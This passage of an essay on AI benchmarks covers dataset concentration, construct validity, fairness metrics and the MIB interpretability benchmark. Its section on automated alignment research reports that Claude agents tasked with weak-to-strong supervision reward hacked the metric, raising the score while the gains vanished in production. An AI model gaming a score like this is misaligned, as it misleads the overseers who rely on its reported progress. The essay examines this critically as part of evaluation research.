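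These cases support a modest version of the fourth premise. A benchmark helps researchers find and copy the improvements that their data and computers already make possible, but it does little for a field that lacks the necessary data and computing power. Benchmarks probably saved years in speech recognition and computer vision, but nobody can say what share of the progress they explain, because their effect depends on the other causes. If doubling the computing power helps only when researchers can tell which experiments worked, the credit can't be sensibly divided between computing power and the benchmark.

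### Koch and Peterson's three eras

Koch and Peterson attribute larger effects to benchmarks than this, both good and bad. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, studied archives, and statistically analyzed 90,000 papers that 14 leading AI venues published between 1993 and 2018. They divide their history into three eras.

In the first period, from the mid-1950s to 1987, researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, so they could not agree on whose theory was ahead. They demonstrated programs on toy problems such as stacking virtual blocks. DARPA gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on what one history of the agency calls "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented their results.

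Benchmarks ended this in the second era, from 1987 to 2011. Researchers no longer had to settle what intelligence was, only to make fewer errors than the competition. Koch and Peterson think this agreement let the field make steady progress. Researchers still worked on a variety of methods, and decision trees, support vector machines (which separate categories by the widest possible margin), Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of popularity. Reviewers also cared about qualities other than accuracy. For example, many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data.

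The third era began in 2012 with AlexNet. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013 onward, while the number on each rival approach stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop, which may be very productive but has no alternative if that crop fails. They argue that when a paper's value depends on getting the best score, the safest career move is to take the current best method and improve it slightly. Fields that judge work by several standards leave more room for a method that is, say, less accurate but easier to understand.

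The dates make it hard to attribute the field's narrowing to benchmarks alone. Benchmarks dominated for about 25 years before the field narrowed, and several approaches flourished side by side throughout that time. Something else must have changed around 2012. According to Koch and Peterson, deep learning could exploit graphics processors and huge datasets in a way its rivals could not, and power moved to companies that owned both. In 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies preferred to build larger models because the improvement was almost guaranteed.

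*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a retitled version of the same study, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where deep learning excelled, and deep learning models were so opaque that reviewers had little else to judge them by. This account fits the dates better than the view that benchmarks alone caused the narrowing.

The narrowing also may not have been a mistake. Doctors stopped studying many treatments for infection once they had antibiotics, and few people would call that a monoculture. Counting papers can show that researchers converged on deep learning, but not whether they abandoned something better. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the approach produced remarkable results but decline to say whether it builds knowledge better or worse than free exploration.

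### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch had earlier measured concentration more directly, with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, in a 2021 study of which datasets researchers use. He described the findings in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). The study covered about 130 research communities, each working on one task, and tens of thousands of papers. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

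$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}$$

Here xᵢ is the number of papers that use dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of papers per dataset. If ten datasets each appear in 10 papers, G is 0. If one appears in 91 papers and the other nine in one paper each, G is 0.81.

Many communities concentrated on a few datasets, and this concentration had been rising since 2015. About 12 of the roughly 400 institutions that created datasets accounted for at least half of all use, mostly through one or two popular datasets each. Communities often borrowed datasets made for other tasks, though this was less common in language research. Orr and Kang cite the same study as finding that over 70 percent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

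Newer figures suggest that a lack of datasets is not the cause. *AgentExpt* (2025), which describes a system for recommending datasets and comparison methods for new experiments, catalogs 68,316 evaluation datasets in 108,825 AI papers. On average, each paper uses three datasets and each dataset appears in fewer than five papers. In neuromorphic computing, a small field that imitates how nerve cells work, *LAND* (2026) finds that most papers introducing a dataset cite only one other dataset paper. Researchers keep making new datasets that few others adopt. Koch suggests that someone who knows of a more suitable dataset may still choose the famous one because reviewers will recognize it.

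Concentration is not a fault in itself, since a common task requires common data, and years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet's rankings. Koch says the study measured a risk and did not show any harm. Borrowing datasets made for other tasks is more worrying. Orr and Kang mention a dataset that was designed to test shopping recommendations and is now commonly used to test whether programs can identify a review's sentiment. The scores may be perfectly comparable and still provide little evidence about the task in the paper's title. The small number of institutions making popular datasets also matters, because they partly decide which problems thousands of other people work on.

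### Ideas that arrive too early

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make a different complaint in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can be repurposed too. The mathematics behind the standard way of training neural networks appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks.

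Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make it harder to keep developing ideas that might only become useful later, because a new approach has to compete immediately with methods that have had years of tuning. They call the resulting loss an "exaptation tax" and expect it to be worst in safety and interpretability research, which they think differs in kind from earlier AI research.

An example with invented scores shows how a field can get stuck:

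| | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 70 | 70 |
| Neural network | 65 | 85 |

A researcher who starts at the top left and changes one thing at a time will find no improvement. Moving to a neural network lowers the score, and buying a graphics processor leaves it unchanged. The best combination requires both changes, so hill climbing, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, doesn't reach it.

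Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulate a larger version of this problem. Each simulated researcher makes N yes-or-no decisions, and the quality of the resulting plan d is

$$f(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\big(d_i;\,S(d_i)\big)$$

where φᵢ is the payoff from decision dᵢ, and S(dᵢ) is the set of K other decisions that affect this payoff. If K is 0, changing one decision at a time always leads to the best plan. As K grows, so does the number of plans that no single change can improve. The researchers can copy their most successful contact or try a change of their own. When they copy more often, the community improves faster at first but explores less in the long run. The simulation concerns AI tools in science, not benchmarks, but a leaderboard also makes the most successful competitor easy to find and copy.

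Neural networks seem to fit the argument. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers moved to them. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, in 1997. Few people cited it for about a decade, though it later powered voice assistants. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco described an early version of neural translation, also in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural systems became competitive after 2014.

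Benchmarks were probably not to blame for most of that 17-year delay. The computers and training methods of 1997 could not have produced a good neural translator, so the benchmarks correctly showed that the method didn't work yet. Once computers and training methods had improved, neural systems won on the same kind of shared test and soon replaced their rivals. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually validated the method, and claim only that they can delay such a change. Their claim is plausible, because some of the training methods might have come sooner if more people had worked on neural translation in the 2000s. BLEU may have added to the delay, since it was poor at comparing different kinds of systems.

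Some of their other examples support benchmarks as much as they undermine them. Attention, a technique that lets a network focus on the relevant words in a sentence, came out of translation research and later became central to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, then adapted attention. Lotfi and colleagues use this to show the value of separate communities with their own standards. But translation researchers had already been competing on shared tests for years when attention emerged, so the example better supports having many different benchmarks than having fewer.

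They also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

### What the critics can and cannot show

Lotfi and colleagues accept that the field has been extraordinarily successful, but argue that benchmarks "harvested" ideas from earlier, less fashionable research. Much of that research, however, was itself done under benchmarks. Koch and Peterson describe neural networks as a constant competitor throughout the second era, when benchmarks were already dominant, so neural networks survived for 25 years under the system that supposedly held them back.

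A deeper problem is that the paper can only draw examples from ideas that eventually succeeded, since nobody can observe the ones that died. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the situation to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison is only partly convincing. A forgotten paper, unlike an extinct species, still exists, and several researchers rediscovered the training method from the Finnish thesis. But a community with the skill to develop an idea can disappear. There is some indirect evidence of this, since a study Lotfi and colleagues cite found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. They admit that computing costs and the dominance of industry may also explain it.

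Protecting exploratory work also risks sheltering weak work. Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to score papers in several ways, so that a very original paper could get in without a high benchmark score, and to choose at random among papers of nearly equal quality. They would protect exploratory projects for a limited time and check their results later. They don't claim they can tell an excellent neglected paper from one that deserves its neglect. The risk has a precedent in the first era of AI, when DARPA protected exploratory work for decades and the field ended up with rival schools, inflated promises and a collapse in funding.

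Lotfi and colleagues answer that if they are wrong, the field loses only some efficiency, while if they are right, it may be discarding what it most needs. But the loss is small only if the field commits few resources, so this is a good argument for setting aside a small part of a budget, not for reorganizing a whole field.

### Choosing questions that have no score

Benchmarks influence both the methods researchers use and the questions they ask. In a reply to Donoho that Lotfi and colleagues quote, Recht compares machine learning to a vast parallel search that settles on goals "where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. Recht had spent years showing how well benchmark rankings hold up, and his criticism doesn't require distrusting them, because a field can rank methods correctly on badly chosen questions.

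Koch and Peterson recount that LeCun once criticized researchers who kept to methods they could prove theorems about. He compared them to people who look for their keys under a street light although they dropped them somewhere else. The same comparison applies to researchers who keep to questions with a leaderboard. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a study of the benchmarks that AI developers highlight, found that many are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. Mathematical answers are easy to check, but that doesn't make mathematics a good sample of what people want from a model.

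Protein research shows how a benchmark can make a related question less attractive to study. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, which is what CASP scored. Koch and Peterson note that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds into that shape. CASP was not meant to answer that question, and the predictions are valuable without an answer. But a young biologist now has to choose between building on AlphaFold, where success will be easy to demonstrate, and studying the folding process, where colleagues may take years to agree on whether there has been any progress.

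A funder can correct for this by asking how valuable an answer would be before asking whether anyone can score it. If the question is valuable and people can check the answers, it may be best to pay for building the missing benchmark. Koch says a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars, and he wants grants for them to go to institutions outside the usual few. A contest may also show early that a question is not ready, as the Fragile Families Challenge did. When nobody yet knows what a right answer would look like, funders have to rely on the slower judgment of other experts and should expect some of the projects they back to fail.

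## What must hold for the argument to apply to a new field

It is easy to build a leaderboard for interpretability or robustness by choosing a dataset and a formula, but hard to know what a higher score would show. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s with tests of anxiety, intelligence and other qualities that nobody can observe directly. They called it the problem of construct validity, and machine learning researchers have since borrowed the idea.

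### Construct validity in psychology

An employer who tests applicants by having them assemble blocks can easily check the test by later comparing their scores with how well they do the job, and may not care what the test measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure. The tester then has to ask what explains the scores.

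In their example, scores on an imaginary test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. In further studies, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how badly a painful electric shock disrupts thinking (0.55), and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these results would be convincing alone, but together they make a good case for anxiety.

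In psychology, a test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of related qualities, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with measures of unrelated ones. AI safety benchmarks have trouble with discriminant validity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarks, cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. A company could then report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, which critics call "safetywashing".

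### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the psychologists' approach to machine learning. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion that somebody draws from a score, not of the benchmark itself, and write the reasoning as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The scores stay the same while the assumptions grow with the ambition of the conclusion:

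| Conclusion | What must also be true | Type of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The model would do about as well on new examples from the same source | The test examples are independent of the model and of each other, come from one distribution, and are numerous enough | Internal |
| It would do about as well on other benchmarks for the task | Performance holds up across related datasets and metrics | External |
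| It is good at the task in general, such as classifying images | The problem, data and metric represent that task | Content |
| It would be useful in a particular application | The metric reflects the costs of errors there, and the test resembles the conditions of use | Consequential |
| No model could do much better | Researchers tried varied enough models, and the data contain the relevant information | Auxiliary |

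The last row shows why even a failed contest is hard to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best entry for any outcome scored 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The low scores may reflect gaps in the data rather than a limit on how well anyone can predict children's lives. Researchers found such gaps when they later interviewed 40 of the children and their families. One child had better grades than the programs predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not covered.

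In weather forecasting, even a very good benchmark can leave a practical question open. WeatherBench compares forecasts with ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 that combines measurements with a physical model. Its organizers use meteorological theory to choose the variables, and they test on a new year of data each year. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning model to beat a leading physical forecasting system on several of WeatherBench's main measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether an energy company should therefore switch to GraphCast.

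Benchmark scores alone don't justify applying the argument to weather forecasting, partly because the longer forecasts of the weather model GraphCast tend to be blurred, which common metrics can reward. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 100 km/h to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecaster who picks one town is either exactly right or off by 100 km/h in both, for an average squared error of 5,000. A forecaster who predicts 50 km/h for both towns has a squared error of only 2,500, even though that outcome is impossible.

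The standard metrics also don't measure some consequences of forecast errors for an energy company. If the company overestimates tomorrow's sunshine, it may schedule too little backup power and cause a blackout, while an underestimate only leaves it with spare power. It needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, but GraphCast gives only one prediction. The company's input data may also be noisier than the carefully processed ERA5 data. It could solve some of these problems by adding its own metrics to WeatherBench, but first it has to work out how serious each kind of error is.

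### Benchmarks for general ability

Deciding what a benchmark should contain is harder when its creators claim it measures something as broad as "language understanding". Raji and colleagues take their title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum said to hold everything in the world, sorted into rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall". They compare the museum to GLUE, a popular collection of English language tests. Its creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and kept eight or nine, partly by ruling out those with licensing problems, awkward formats or little room for improvement. GLUE did not properly test how programs handle negation.

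Raji and colleagues think more tests would not solve this. Someone would first need a theory of what language understanding consists of, and then choose tests that cover it. Without such a theory, companies can read almost anything into a score. In 2021 Microsoft presented its model's better-than-human result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues point out that DARPA's original tests were meant to prevent such "glamour and deceit", and that these benchmarks now encourage it.

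Raji and colleagues are right that a benchmark can fail to support the broad claims made from it, but it may still help researchers choose between methods. They note that GLUE first demonstrated the success of BERT, an influential language model. Freiesleben and Zezulka, like Hardt, trust ImageNet's rankings but not its error rates. "Interpretability" and "robustness" are at least as broad as "language understanding", so researchers who build a benchmark for either should name the narrower thing it tests.

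### Five conditions from the three histories

Speech recognition, machine translation and ImageNet suggest five conditions under which a shared score can guide a field:

1. The right answer does not depend on the methods under test.
2. Scoring is cheap and gives the same result each time.
3. Researchers can check gains against a slower criterion that they trust.
4. The score remains informative after researchers have optimized for it.
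5. Trivial methods score badly.

An independent answer lets a referee settle disputes, and quick scoring let speech recognition researchers run experiments every hour. A field also needs a slower check, as in translation, where human ratings exposed the faults of BLEU. Optimization needs a separate condition because, after researchers repeatedly reused ImageNet's photographs, the models' rankings held but their accuracy figures did not. The last condition is easy to forget because good metrics already meet it. BLEU, for example, meets it only because it limits credit for repeated words and penalizes translations that are too short.

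| Condition | Speech recognition | Machine translation | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answer | Yes, a transcript typed by a person | Partly, since many translations are right and people must judge them | Mostly, though about a fifth of images fit several labels |
| Cheap, repeatable scoring | Yes | Yes for BLEU, no for human ratings | Yes |
| Slower trusted check | Partly, through sponsors' own tasks, where systems did worse | Yes, through yearly human ratings | Partly, through new photographs and practical datasets, mostly after the contest ended |
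| Informative after optimization | Mostly, though systems did badly in unfamiliar recording conditions | For BLEU, only among similar systems | Yes for rankings, no for accuracy figures |
| Trivial methods fail | Yes, printing nothing gives a 100% error rate | Yes, after two corrections to the formula | Yes, five random guesses give a 99.5% error rate |

None of the three fields fully met every condition. Translation has no single right answer, but regular checks by human judges partly made up for that. In a field with neither an independent answer nor a trusted check, teams could raise their scores for years without anyone being able to tell whether the research was improving.

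The conditions come from three successes, so they may not all be necessary. They are also not sufficient. The Fragile Families Challenge had independent answers, scoring that took little effort, and a scale on which trivial guesses scored zero, but the data contained too little information for anyone to do well.

### Is there a right answer about safety?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that research on alignment, interpretability and safety cannot meet the first of these conditions. AI researchers used to ask whether machines could behave intelligently, and could often test this against facts. A photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go are settled before the game begins. Researchers now also ask whether machines can be intelligent in a way that is aligned with human values, interpretable and safe. Lotfi and colleagues say the right answers to this question don't exist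 until people construct them through deliberation. People also disagree about the standards and keep revising them. If a field adopts a benchmark before it knows what it wants, they expect it to make progress toward whichever definition caught on first.

Fairness is their most convincing example, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the score. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime. In group A, 50 of 100 people go on to do so, and in group B, 20 of 100 do:

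| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Share of all reoffenders it flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of the others it wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The program cannot equalize all three percentages as long as it makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates. People have to decide which percentage matters most, even if a benchmark measures each one accurately.

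Translation is a problem for Lotfi and colleagues' argument. No fact of nature makes one translation better than another, and researchers have several times changed how they ask people to judge translations. Yet they have built a working contest for metrics based on those judgments. Lotfi and colleagues would presumably reply that people broadly agree on what a translation is for. That is true, but it makes the difference between translation and safety largely one of degree, while Lotfi and colleagues insist it is one of kind.

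Some claims about interpretability and robustness are also factual claims about a model. If a researcher says that one part of a network makes it answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, others can disable that part and see whether the answer changes. If a company claims that no small change in brightness will make its program misread a certain photograph, the claim is true or false regardless of opinion, even if checking every possible change is impractical. People still have to decide whether the explanation is useful and which changes matter in practice. Lotfi and colleagues are right that a benchmark can't settle those questions, but once people have settled them, they can often use a benchmark to test the factual claims.

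Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that questions as important as alignment, interpretability and safety need more measurement, not less. Training on human feedback, for example, succeeded because researchers could evaluate it. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field needs metrics for these questions, but they oppose letting metrics decide which research gets published and funded before anyone has shown that the metrics track the real goal. They see no record for safety benchmarks comparable to the decades of experience that gave researchers confidence in capability benchmarks.

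This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a metric could earn that record without people using it. Cronbach and Meehl describe one way, which they call lifting ourselves "by our bootstraps". People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable, and valued the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with them. It then proved better than touch. Different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer.

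Fallible human judgment can therefore be a legitimate place to start, but their other example is less reassuring. Early intelligence tests won acceptance because their results matched teachers' opinions of their pupils, and by 1955 psychologists trusted the tests over the teachers. No theory comparable to the physics of heat explained what the tests measured, and their meaning is still in dispute. An interpretability metric that matches expert judgment at first may later be explained by such a theory, or its meaning may stay in dispute too. Lotfi and colleagues also warn that a premature metric is much harder to replace once it becomes part of the law. Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including those for identifying models that pose systemic risks.

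### When physics supplies the answer

Scientific machine learning is an easier field for a common task, because researchers can often compute the right answer from an equation. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, started with two standard problems. One is the Lorenz system, three equations that describe how the quantities x, y and z change over time:

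$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=rx-xz-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-bz$$

With the values they chose (σ = 10, r = 28, b = 8/3), the system is chaotic, so a tiny error at the start soon ruins a forecast. The other problem, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, describes a chaotic pattern that varies in space as well as time. Competitors receive part of a computed solution and have to forecast what comes next, remove noise that the organizers added, or predict how the system behaves with different settings. The basic score is

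$$E=100\left(1-\frac{\lVert X_{\text{true}}-X_{\text{pred}}\rVert}{\lVert X_{\text{true}}\rVert}\right)$$

where the vertical bars measure the overall size of a set of numbers. A perfect prediction scores 100. Someone who predicts zero everywhere scores 0, and anyone who does worse than that gets a negative score.

Comparing methods with a trivial baseline can reveal how poorly they perform. On Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, only 5 of 12 well-known methods had an average above zero over the twelve tasks, and the best averaged 18.9. On the short Lorenz forecast, an established method scored 51.8, while predicting the average of the data scored 51.7.

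A companion proposal, *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, uses a small experiment to argue for a referee. The researchers trained the same type of network 1,000 times to continue a simple curve beyond the range of the training data, changing only the random starting values. All the versions fit the training data well, but their errors on the full curve ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A team that scored itself could publish only the version with the lowest error.

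The organizers had the equations, but chaos makes an exact long-range forecast impossible, so they chose to compare the overall statistics of the predicted and true behavior. They accept that other measures might be better. The companion proposal also acknowledges that a common task can't judge how well a theory explains something. Newton's laws at first predicted the planets' positions little better than Kepler's earlier model did. Their great advantage became clear when people applied them to new problems, eventually including a moon landing. A leaderboard for planetary positions would have shown almost no progress. This should worry interpretability researchers, whose main goal is explanation.

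### When AI agents do the hill climbing

All three histories concern people, who get tired and can try only so many ideas in a week. AI agents now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment by the company that makes the Claude language models. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher, as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric was the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovered:

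$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{score of the student after training}-\text{score of the teacher}}{\text{best score the student could reach}-\text{score of the teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80, a student that scores 70 after training has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost around $18,000 in total.

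The score was less impressive as evidence that the method was useful. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the agents also found ways to reward hack, which means raising a score without achieving what it stands for. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains then vanished in production. The agents were excellent at raising the score, but it took a check outside the experiment to show that the gain did not carry over.

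A second experiment, from August 2026, came closer to ordinary safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude trained models to improve on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The company calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". This time the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in Petri, a separate audit that tests a model over longer conversations. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score alone, but Petri is also automated, so it needs its own comparison with human judgment.

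Agents make two of the conditions for a useful score harder to meet. They can optimize for the score much harder than people did, and the slower check, such as human ratings, doesn't speed up with them. If agents do a year's worth of tuning in a week, a yearly round of human ratings will come after about fifty times as much tuning as before. ImageNet's good record may not carry over to agents, because it probably depended partly on researchers trying similar models. Nine copies of one language model may also try similar approaches, which would limit overfitting to the score, but it isn't safe to assume they will.

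Withholding the test data stops agents from reading the answers, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting a flaw in the metric. A second criterion, hidden from the agents during their search, would offer some protection, as long as people don't keep sending the agents back to work until they pass it. At $22 an hour, the agents' time may soon be the cheapest part of such a project, and the savings would be well spent on checking their results.

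## Interpretability: scoring how well an explanation matches the model

The researcher Zach Furman has argued that interpretability has "no scoreboard", so it can't be as loose with evidence as other fields in machine learning. Someone working on image recognition can try ideas quickly on weak statistical evidence, because a bad idea won't raise the score for long. Interpretability researchers have no comparable way to find out that they have misunderstood a network. Furman's examples are studies of individual neurons, sparse autoencoders, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have decided the answer. Each caused excitement, then stalled when closer tests showed that much of the apparent insight was noise or held only in selected cases.

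Furman concedes that this is a bit harsh and that sparse autoencoders may still have promise. His most vivid evidence is a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The results looked plausible but did not explain how the chip works.

One reply came from a developer of InterpBench, a set of models trained to contain known mechanisms so that researchers can check whether a method finds them. Furman welcomed the idea but doubted that anyone could trust such a benchmark enough to simply optimize for its score. Another reply was that interpretability research answers no important questions, and that researchers settle for predicting what a network will do, which anyone can learn by running it. This goes too far, because running a network only shows how it behaves on the inputs tried, while a good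 explanation might also cover other inputs.

Leaderboards for interpretability now exist, so Furman's phrase is no longer literally true. But his doubt still applies, because a high rank on one may not mean that anyone understands the network.

### How MIB works

The most thorough of these is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues describe in *MIB*. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out, part by part, how a network computes its answers. MIB has two tracks, one for finding the parts of a model that perform a task and one for finding where the model stores a particular piece of information. Both use four tasks:

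- completing a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to" with the right name;
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions that already contain the answer, such as the color of a box that the question describes as brown;
- answering multiple-choice science questions from grade school.

Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because they had not.

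Four of MIB's five models are ordinary language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million adjustable numbers, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The fifth is an InterpBench model with a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 percent of the answers right. Unlike MNIST, MIB has a referee. Teams can practice on a public test set, but to get an official score they must upload their results to a server, which scores them on private examples.

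### The faithfulness score

In the first track, teams look for a *circuit*, a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform the task. A team gives each connection an importance score. The server then keeps only the most important connections, at nine sizes ranging from 0.1 percent to half of the model.

The server runs the model on a second, *counterfactual* input with a different right answer, such as the same sentence with other names. It then runs the model on the original input, but instead of deleting the components outside the circuit, it replaces their activity with what it was on the counterfactual input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still rank the original answer above the counterfactual one.

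The strength of this preference, m, is the model's raw score for the original answer minus its raw score for the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a full model N is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the team's circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80 percent of the preference that the replaced activity had removed.

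MIB turns the faithfulness of the nine circuits into two metrics, because researchers mean different things by a good circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 favors the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which raises its CPR but counts as an error in CMD. One standard method reached a CPR of 3.20 on the names task. Such circuits may be useful to someone looking for the parts that help most, but they describe the model's normal behavior poorly.

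Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for this track were a refined form of *attribution patching* and methods that learn which connections to keep. Attribution patching uses calculus to estimate how much the output would change if a component's activity were different, which is much faster than replacing the components one at a time.

### Neurons did as well as sparse autoencoders

The second track concerns *causal variables*, the intermediate results that a model might compute on its way to an answer. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 13 and 25 does not. If researchers think they have found where a model stores the carried digit, they can run the model on both sums and copy the activity there from the 17 + 25 run into the 13 + 25 run. This should raise the tens digit by one, changing the model's answer from 38 to 48. The score is the share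 of such swaps that change the output as predicted.

To make the swap, a team first needs a *featurizer*, which rewrites the model's activity in a form where the variable is easier to isolate. Sparse autoencoders are one option, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is another. DAS learns from labeled examples how to rotate the activity so that a few of its dimensions carry the variable. The simplest option is to leave the activity as it is and choose among its original dimensions, which researchers loosely call neurons.

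DAS generally did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons, except for one variable in one model, the continent that a city is on. This is a serious result for sparse autoencoders, because their main attraction is that their features should be more meaningful than neurons. DAS has an advantage over both because it learns from examples of the variable it has to find. Comparing sparse autoencoders with neurons is fairer, since neither learns from such examples.

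Some of the results that Arad and colleagues report also show how a trivial method can do well. These are the percentages of successful swaps for the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2, a model from Google:

| What the experimenter swaps | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions found by DAS | 95 | 97 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 99 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 73 | 90 |
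| All the activity at that point | 61 | 100 |

The method in the last row isolates nothing, yet it has the highest score in the best layer. Presumably the activity in some layer already contains the finished answer, so copying all of it copies the answer too. Averaging over layers correctly ranks this method last, but a researcher who reported only the best layer would rank it first.

### A small contest

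The shared task at BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models, was an open contest using MIB. It is the closest that interpretability has come to the yearly contests in machine translation, though only four teams entered, three in the circuit track and one in the other track. They submitted ten methods in total.

The contest produced useful ideas. One circuit team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods and got the best CPR overall. Another noticed that some connections helped on certain examples and hurt on others, so it resampled the training data many times and dropped the connections whose effect kept changing sign. This method did especially well on CMD. Both teams built on methods that MIB had already tested, as a defender of common tasks would hope.

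The ranking was less conclusive. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. Only one team's method had scores for most of the eleven combinations of model and task, while the other two teams covered three each. The names task in GPT-2 left hardly any room for improvement, since the best earlier methods already had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The entries had 0.02 or 0.03. The method that did so well on CMD elsewhere got 0.45 on the multiple-choice questions in Llama, where an older method had 0.09. The private test for those questions has only 50 examples, so small differences there mean little.

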